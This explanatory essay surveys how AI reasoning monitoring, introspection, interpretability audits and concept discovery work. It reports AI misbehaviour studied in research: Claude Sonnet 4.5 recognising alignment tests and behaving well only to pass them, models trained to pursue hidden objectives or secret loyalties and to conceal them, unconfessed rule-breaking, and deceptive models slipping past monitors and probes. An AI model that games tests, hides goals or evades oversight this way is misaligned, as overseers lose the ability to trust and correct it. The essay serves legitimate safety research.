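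AISI also measured how much mathematics Astra could do without written reasoning. It estimated how long each competition problem would take a person. Astra solved half of the problems at an estimated 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half at 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had been in its training data.

In December AISI published a wider study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concluded that "several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the study estimated that Astra could solve, without writing out its working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for any model tested earlier.

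This weakens the argument from necessity. Models used to have to work through a problem in writing if it would take a good student half an hour, and a monitor could read that work. Longer tasks still require writing, but in one generation, models have become able to do much longer tasks without it.

OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater ability, not to its design or to training that graded its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts this is the whole explanation. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he estimates that greater ability alone would have raised the maths figure to between 5 and 9 minutes. He also points out that Astra uses some recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once before writing a token. OpenAI thinks this had little effect. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without knowing more about the architecture.

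### Opaque serial depth

Reporting a model's opaque serial depth, a measure from Google DeepMind, would disclose part of that information without revealing the whole design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. The hypothetical models below all have 40 layers and use 1,000 tokens or steps of reasoning.

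| Design | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: the model writes a token after each pass through its layers | 40 layers |
| Recurrent depth: it runs its layers four times before each token | 160 layers |
| Latent reasoning: it feeds its last activations back in instead of a token | 40,000 layers |

The third model could do all its reasoning without writing any of it down. Published figures are larger than the ones here because they count individual operations. The measure also depends on what people count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a block of text over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the figure for a comparable Gemma model, if people can interpret what passes between the rounds, and at most 608,016, or 28.6 times, if they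 cannot.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for what counts as readable. Developers could apply it before training a model, because it depends on the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will run. In models with published weights, opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

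Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but not how much it can do in those steps. A model might find a shortcut that replaces 200 applications of a rule with one calculation. Ordinary further training can teach such shortcuts, and Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure not to change with that training. If OpenAI is right that recurrent depth contributed little to Astra's results, then most of the improvement in maths done without written working came from doing more in each run of steps, which a depth figure would not show.

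Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator could check the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures. Companies would also share their other evidence about monitorability and publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance.

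Redwood Research suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, either instead of measuring depth (the number of layers) or alongside it. This would detect some changes that measuring depth would miss. If a new training method doubled a model's ability without written reasoning but barely raised its overall ability, developers would have a warning even if the number of layers had not changed. The proposal would require companies to disclose some trade secrets, which Redwood considers justified by the public interest.

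### Whether a model can observe its own state

A model can give a plausible answer about itself without drawing on anything inside it. When asked how it added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, though it adds in another way. To tell whether a model is reporting its internal state or guessing, researchers need to know what that state is, and the simplest way to know is to induce it themselves.

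Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He recorded a model's activations when the prompt mentioned a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave a direction *v* for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, asked whether it noticed one, and changed its activations from *h* to

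*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. A trial succeeded if the model reported a planted thought before it had named the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise notice that it kept writing about bread and infer the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported a planted thought in the 100 trials where nothing was planted. A weak injection usually went unnoticed, and a very strong one could make the model's replies incoherent.

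In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in its earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. This is evidence that the answer depended partly on the model's earlier internal state. It also shows that a report can depend on that state and still be wrong about how the state arose.

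Others have reproduced the basic result in open models, but the details are less encouraging. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B also named the planted concept 20% of the time. Its performance collapsed when the researchers changed the question's format, for instance by offering a choice of concepts. But it could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that larger open models could often detect a disturbance but not identify it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

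Some models have a limited and unreliable ability to detect changes in their own activations. But detecting a planted concept is much easier to define than explaining a decision, and a 20% success rate with single words doesn't show that a model can accurately explain why it recommended a drug.

### Training models to explain themselves and report faults

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can accurately describe how it makes decisions. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated preferences, for example by giving quiet surroundings twice the weight of natural light. They never told the model these weights, but when they asked about them, its answers matched the learned weights fairly well. Training it on correct answers made its reports more accurate, including for decisions that this training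 did not cover.

That is more promising than the addition example, because the model had no textbook method to repeat and described something that governed its choices. Transluce applies the same idea to features and activations by training explainers on the results of interpretability experiments. Both methods need correct explanations to train on, which researchers have for preferences they planted but seldom for those that arose in ordinary training.

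OpenAI tried a less demanding kind of report in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). After answering, a version of GPT-5 listed the instructions it should have followed and reported whether it had. Training rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke a rule and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases.

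That figure looks better than the rate of honest reporting. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases and reports half of them, it has unreported violations in only 5% of cases, but a person who relied on its confessions would miss half of the violations. The method also depends on a judge that can tell whether a confession is honest. If the judge makes mistakes, training can favour a model that reports what the judge would believe, as with the human simulator in the vault.

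Developers could also train the chain of thought to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding models for this made their behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning, including for models whose monitorability had deteriorated. The gains were linked to improvements in faithfulness. This approach differs in aim from penalising bad thoughts, which can train a model to leave them out, but it still grades the reasoning and so loses some of the protection that came from leaving the text alone. Nobody has yet established how well the gains persist under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

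### Frankness needs an outside check

A model's frank account of its own reasoning has a practical advantage over every method that starts from the network. A doctor can act on "I gave this answer because the patient suggested it" without knowing which circuit was involved. The same account would be useful from a model with an entirely new architecture, provided it was true.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's self-report alone whether it is true. In almost all the studies where they could grade self-reports, they relied on a fact they had arranged, such as a hint, a planted concept or a set of preferences. Outside the laboratory, people have to look for observable consequences or compare the report with evidence from the model's activations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Astra's results. OpenAI still wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but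 also sees a need for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on reading the chain of thought.

Reasoning that relies on a non-human concept is harder for a model to report, though perhaps not impossible. In Cotra's side-effects example, the model could write that it was relying on a pattern it could not name and list the patients it expected to fall ill. Doctors could follow those patients and learn whether to trust the prediction before they learned what the pattern was. Llama could judge the strength of an injected concept it could not reliably identify, which is slight evidence that a model might detect such a pattern in itself. This evidence is at best indirect, because the injected concepts all had ordinary names.

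## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A non-human concept is hard to put into ordinary words, and a researcher who finds one in a model's activations may not recognise it. Another approach is to teach people the concept. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023). The study is the best-known direct test of whether people can learn something that only a machine has worked out.

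DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It never saw a human game, so nothing in its training pushed it towards human ideas about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many of those ideas in its network. The overlap may be smaller in the layers that matter most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They found that its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers.

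Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people do not have. The usual example of such knowledge is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players still discuss the move, but according to Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, nobody quite knows how to generalise from it.

In the 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim explained why chess suits this kind of experiment. Games have a clear winner, ratings show who the best players are, and researchers can test whether players have learned something by giving them a new position. Medicine has none of these advantages. Good doctors disagree with one another, so it is hard even to decide whom to teach.

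### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and selects the line of play that looks best. It also leaves a record of the lines it rejected.

Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's activations. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the *v* that minimises

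|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. Minimising the sum sets most entries of *v* to zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the choice. A vector of only zeros would also meet the condition, so the calculation has to exclude it. The inequality is reversed for a plan meant to prevent something. The researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, to make *v* less likely to be noise or a mixture of concepts.

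They applied this method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one had an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own, then counted the independent directions in the activations. In layer 19, the activations had 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the grandmasters', so the network seems to have represented something in them that was absent from the human games.

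### Two filters

The method produced many candidate concepts. Some were familiar chess ideas, and others applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected example positions and chose a student, an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

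The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining *v* from the main directions in human games, and again from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. Schut, who had played chess professionally, then removed silly concepts from the rest by hand.

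The novelty score measures whether a pattern occurs in games people have played. A grandmaster could know an idea without having had a chance to use it, so a high score does not prove that the idea is new to everyone.

### A concept without a name

One concept led AlphaZero to give up its queen. In that position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a square near the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further along the diagonal, where a pawn could attack it and drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around Black's king. White could later exchange the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White gained nothing immediately but still had the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

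A second example of this concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice many moves later. The researchers described the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledged that this description might be incomplete and that what the examples have in common is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and so may have partly learned something the researchers could not fully define.

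### The four players' scores

Each of the four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. They studied three or four concepts each, in three phases.

1. They tried to find the best continuation in about four puzzles for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines of play AlphaZero preferred.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody gave them a verbal explanation or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

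| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards.

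The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because this mix of results and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be well above zero with a standard error of 0.3.

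One strength of the design is that the puzzles in the third phase were new, so the players could not have succeeded by remembering moves. The players were also so good that ordinary chess instruction is unlikely to explain their improvement, since Kim said that their coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing. AlphaZero's choice is not always the best possible move, but its results against other players are a good reason to trust it, even without an explanation.

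The main weakness of the human experiment is that it had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero solutions before taking the same final test. Seeing any dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might teach a strong player to look for strange moves, whatever concept those solutions illustrate. Schut and colleagues argued that top players are less likely to be influenced in this way because they already look for unobvious ideas. The experiment with the student network did include a comparison of this kind. Students that learned from a concept's examples also improved on random positions, so part of what they learned was general.

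Since each player studied different concepts, when a player failed to learn one, the study cannot show whether the concept was hard, the player was tired, or the puzzles were unusually hard. Kim remarked that there were some concepts none of the experts learned, but each of those concepts was taught to only one player.

The filters also limit the conclusion. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples, so their results do not show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Many of the other 97.6% were probably familiar or not really concepts, so their exclusion does not show that people could not learn them. The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, provides fairly good evidence that the best human players can learn some non-human concepts.

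### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles work in chess because an expert can study a position and AlphaZero's move and work out the reasons for it. Most subjects have no such puzzles. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words instead, both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach to machines.

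The practical argument for naming a concept is that a word is shorter than a description. A long enough description might convey any concept, but without the word "house" it would be hard to discuss buildings, or to combine the idea with others to make "houseboat". A useful word also leaves out most of the detail, unlike a complete map of a network.

The other argument concerns bias. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. Kim's talk described a related mistake. Researchers had used a popular family of tools to highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and the results seemed informative because people can see pixels. In 2018,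 Kim and colleagues found that the highlights looked virtually the same after they randomised the classifier's weights.

The researchers create a word by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. They put the new token in requests, pair each request with a preferred and a rejected answer, and adjust the numbers so that the model favours the preferred one. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word.

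Two of their experiments taught human concepts to Google's Gemma model. One new word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. They tested this second word by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. With the word, it found the number far more often.

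A third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M" and got one in effusive language, but Gemma refused when they asked for one that was "extremely *not* good_M". Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured something about its standards. But its scores for the two kinds of answer differed only modestly, averaging 3.8 and 3.2, and anyone could have learned that Gemma marks refusals down by reading the scores.

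Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for a concept does not mean understanding it. A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, therefore asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check an answer, the researchers put Gemma's description in a request in place of the word and calculated

(score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

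A result of 100% means the description changes the model's answers as much as expected from the training examples. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the words themselves averaged 92% and long descriptions 83%. Single-word synonyms did much worse, at 25% for the first one Gemma suggested.

The researchers had trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. This made little sense to them, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to the training examples. "Lack" also worked on Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. It matters for reading a model's reasoning because an ordinary English word can have a meaning that is shared by models but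 unknown to people.

The researchers chose mostly human concepts, so these experiments provide little evidence about concepts people lack. The closest to a machine concept was answers that Gemini would rate as more probable. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a new word for them and 28% of the time when given examples instead. Neither paper tested whether people could learn a machine's concept from its new word, as the chess study did with puzzles.

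Training discourages natural language autoencoders from using unfamiliar vocabulary, a problem that new words could ease. If the verbalizer had a new token for a concept with no name, it would not have to use an existing word such as "fatigue", though readers would still have to learn what the token meant.

### A model that teaches its user

Schut and colleagues suggested that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to language models. In agentic interpretability, a model "proactively assists human understanding" over a long conversation. It tracks what the user knows and adapts its explanations, while the user learns to predict the model.

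A hypothetical chess tutor finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positions. It would introduce a concept under a new name, super_chess_37, with puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. Researchers could then test whether the player had learned the concept by showing them new positions and asking whether it applies. The same test would work for a model's idea of a good answer. After discussing that idea with the model, a user would try to predict which new answers the model will prefer.

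Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation gives an incomplete picture of a model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They therefore recommend inspecting the model's internals for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals, and think their own approach is better suited to helping people learn and to integrating AI into society.

A model that teaches people can also mislead them unintentionally. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior, much as native speakers cannot state the rules of their own grammar. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that each explanation also depends on how the conversation unfolds, which makes results hard to reproduce.

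Because the user model represents what a pupil understands, it also gives the tutor information about which false explanations the pupil would accept. If developers reward the tutor for satisfying pupils, training could produce something like the human simulator in the vault example. AlphaZero had no such information about the grandmasters and could show them only moves. A dishonest chess tutor would risk exposure when its pupils began losing games, but a patient who learned a false theory of a drug's side effects might not find out for years.

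As a partial safeguard against deception, Kim and colleagues suggest changing a model's activations while it explains itself, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. This could catch some lies, because a deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with changes it did not choose. But researchers can't tell that an explanation is wrong unless they know what their change should do, so the method would help least with concepts they do not yet understand.

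They also propose using language models in place of human pupils, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. That would be risky for this purpose. Gemini responded to "lack" as Gemma did, so the word would have passed as a successful explanation in a test with Gemini as the pupil.

### Three answers to the scaling question

Cotra's doubt about concepts people do not have matters more as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen, because a machine that surpasses people must, by definition, do things people do not know how to do. Others expect the gap to shrink, because larger models have become better at using human language.

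The chess study supports the idea that people can learn the new concepts, but it took four of the best players in the world to study 13 of them, and they still missed about half of the final puzzles. Finding concepts may be easier to scale than teaching them, because the method used on AlphaZero needs no human labels, while people have limited time to study the results. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates the method to Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should keep working on superhuman systems.

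Other models can interpret a system on people's behalf. Earlier versions of AlphaZero learned its concepts from examples, and Gemini wrote the long descriptions of Gemma's new words by summarizing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. These descriptions often worked almost as well as the words themselves. A chain of models might pass explanations from each system to a slightly weaker one until they reached people, but people would then have to trust the chain. If two models share a meaning that people lack, the second can pass on the first one's explanation without detecting that people will misunderstand it.

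Checking can sometimes replace understanding, as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge released no paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified all 17 million lines after several independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed it and a later version of 76,000 lines. Understanding has come more slowly. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran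 to more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Terence Tao places the result at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with AI help two days after the release still relied on 13 unproved statements.

This worked because people understood the question. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, and the community used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People could then trust the answer without following the argument or knowing whether Claude had used any concept that mathematicians lack.

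Few questions about what an AI system is doing can be put in this form. Nobody can write "this is good advice for this patient" as a statement in Lean, and a proof about a drug would be only as reliable as its assumptions about the body. In the vault example, everyone understands the question "is the diamond still there?", but no program can check the answer step by step.

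## Two laboratories stop aiming first at full explanation

No program can check whether a language model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. For several years, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to answer such questions by fully explaining how a network computes its outputs. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was putting more immediate problems first. Anthropic's team did much the same a year later.

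These decisions bear on whether understanding models' internals should be a central problem for alignment, a question left over from the 2021 exchange in which Yudkowsky and Hubinger gave transparency very high priority. People who argue about this often treat three claims as one: that transparency is necessary for safety, that it is tractable, and that it should get the next unit of effort. Someone can accept the first claim without the other two. They may believe that nobody will make a superhuman system safe without reading its internals, and still want the next researcher to work on behavioural tests because useful readings are too far off.

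### Amodei and the argument from deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgency in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a checkup, something like an MRI scan for AI, that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power and any weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

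He was more confident about a later date, and would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan might well come too late. This is why he called it a race and urged other companies to spend more on interpretability.

The argument from deception is in a footnote. Developers can look for deceit by talking to a model, but Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it. In terms of probability,

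odds of deception after a test = odds before × P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | honest)

If a deceptive model passes every test that an honest one passes, the fraction is 1, and even a thousand passed tests do not change the odds.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, partial example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition. Subtracting it during the tests raised the rate to roughly 8% and partly repaired the tests, which had stopped working.

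This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can be useful, but it doesn't show that transparency is necessary. The researchers still learned about the misalignment by watching what the model did. To repair it, Lindsey's team needed only one direction, not anything close to a full picture of the model's internals. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them at best.

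### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth of the size. If a description that short captured what the model does, the model would not have needed to be so large. A summary can keep the main patterns by dropping rare cases, but models are large mostly so that they can handle rare cases, and the danger often lies in those cases.

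The argument is strong against trying to explain a whole model, but much weaker against trying to answer one question about it. Whether a model has recognised a test, for example, is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is as short for a network with a trillion weights as for one with a million.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared an obvious theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers tried another collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive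 fewer resources.

They still want to work on the model's internals, but they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations is an example. They add that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so Amodei's comparison fits their approach better than his. The disagreement about tractability is therefore narrower than the title of their article suggests, because it concerns how detailed an account of a network people should try for.

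### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He gave up that position in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing is much harder. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Interpretability tools make errors even when no model is trying to fool them, and a search that finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and expects no existing method to reach that for a system far cleverer than people.

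He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence, because it may fail in different cases from the other layers. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the failures are independent, together they miss only 6%. If every model that fools the tests also fools the probe, they still miss 20%, so the probe adds nothing. Catching 99.9% of deceptive models with layers that each miss 20% would take five independent layers, and independence is hard to achieve against a system that is trying to get past all of them.

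In replies to Nanda's essay, some readers defended a more ambitious role for interpretability. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for no more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third thought that overseers do not need a complete inventory, only to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That is a much easier goal, but a falling measurement could also mean that the deception had moved somewhere the tools do not cover.

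Nanda thought that for early powerful systems, reading the chain of thought was easier than interpretability and probably more useful. He also listed other methods that need little or no interpretability: editing the written reasoning so that the model concludes it is not in a test, questioning many copies that cannot coordinate, and setting traps. His ranking depended on models continuing to write down the important parts of their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has since given reason to doubt that they will.

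### Four teams and a hidden objective

Audits test more directly whether examining a model's internals helps. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the original audit of the model that put chocolate in recipes to please reward models. The model had been trained on descriptions of reward-model flaws and rewarded for exploiting only some of them, but it exploited others too, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits.

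Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of that data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it. Amodei cited the exercise as practical experience with interpretability, but claimed only that some of the winning teams had used interpretability tools productively.

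He was right to be modest about the result, because the teams that could look inside the model could also search the documents that had created the problem. The result therefore doesn't show how much interpretability helped and how much the data did. There were also only four teams, and one failed. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the team without it would be the one that failed. Anthropic's later test of autoencoders that write explanations is better evidence that access to a model's internals can help, because the auditing agent didn't have the training data, though it still failed in most attempts.

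*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used many more models. It implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked from outside, especially those that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that did well when tested alone made no difference once the agent had them. An investigator may ignore a useful clue from a tool, or be unable to distinguish it from the surrounding noise.

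In all these experiments, as in the studies of planted secrets, researchers had implanted the problem themselves, and the results also depended on how they had done it. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, and the model in the 2025 game had learned about its flaws from documents. A tool's success in that game may therefore be weak evidence that it would find problems that arise in other ways.

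### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, warned that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. DeepMind's team ran into a version of this problem in its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of its 2024. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which the team published in March 2025, reported how useful the autoencoders' features were for detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

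The researchers compared two kinds of classifier. An ordinary probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activations, *w* · *h* + *b*. The alternative takes a weighted sum of only a few of the autoencoder's features:

c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ + b

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and the cᵢ are weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected this second classifier to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request. People can inspect the features, and a classifier built from meaningful parts seemed less likely to latch onto accidents of the training examples.

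The opposite happened. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on requests unlike those in its training. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests.

A likely cause is information that the autoencoder throws away. It replaces *h* with an approximation *ĥ*, leaving an error *e*, so that

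*w* · *h* = *w* · *ĥ* + *w* · *e*

A classifier built on the features has no access to the last term, *e*. If some of the information that marks a request as harmful is in *e*, no choice of weights will recover it. Consistent with this, even an ordinary probe did worse on unfamiliar requests when the researchers gave it the approximation instead of the original activations.

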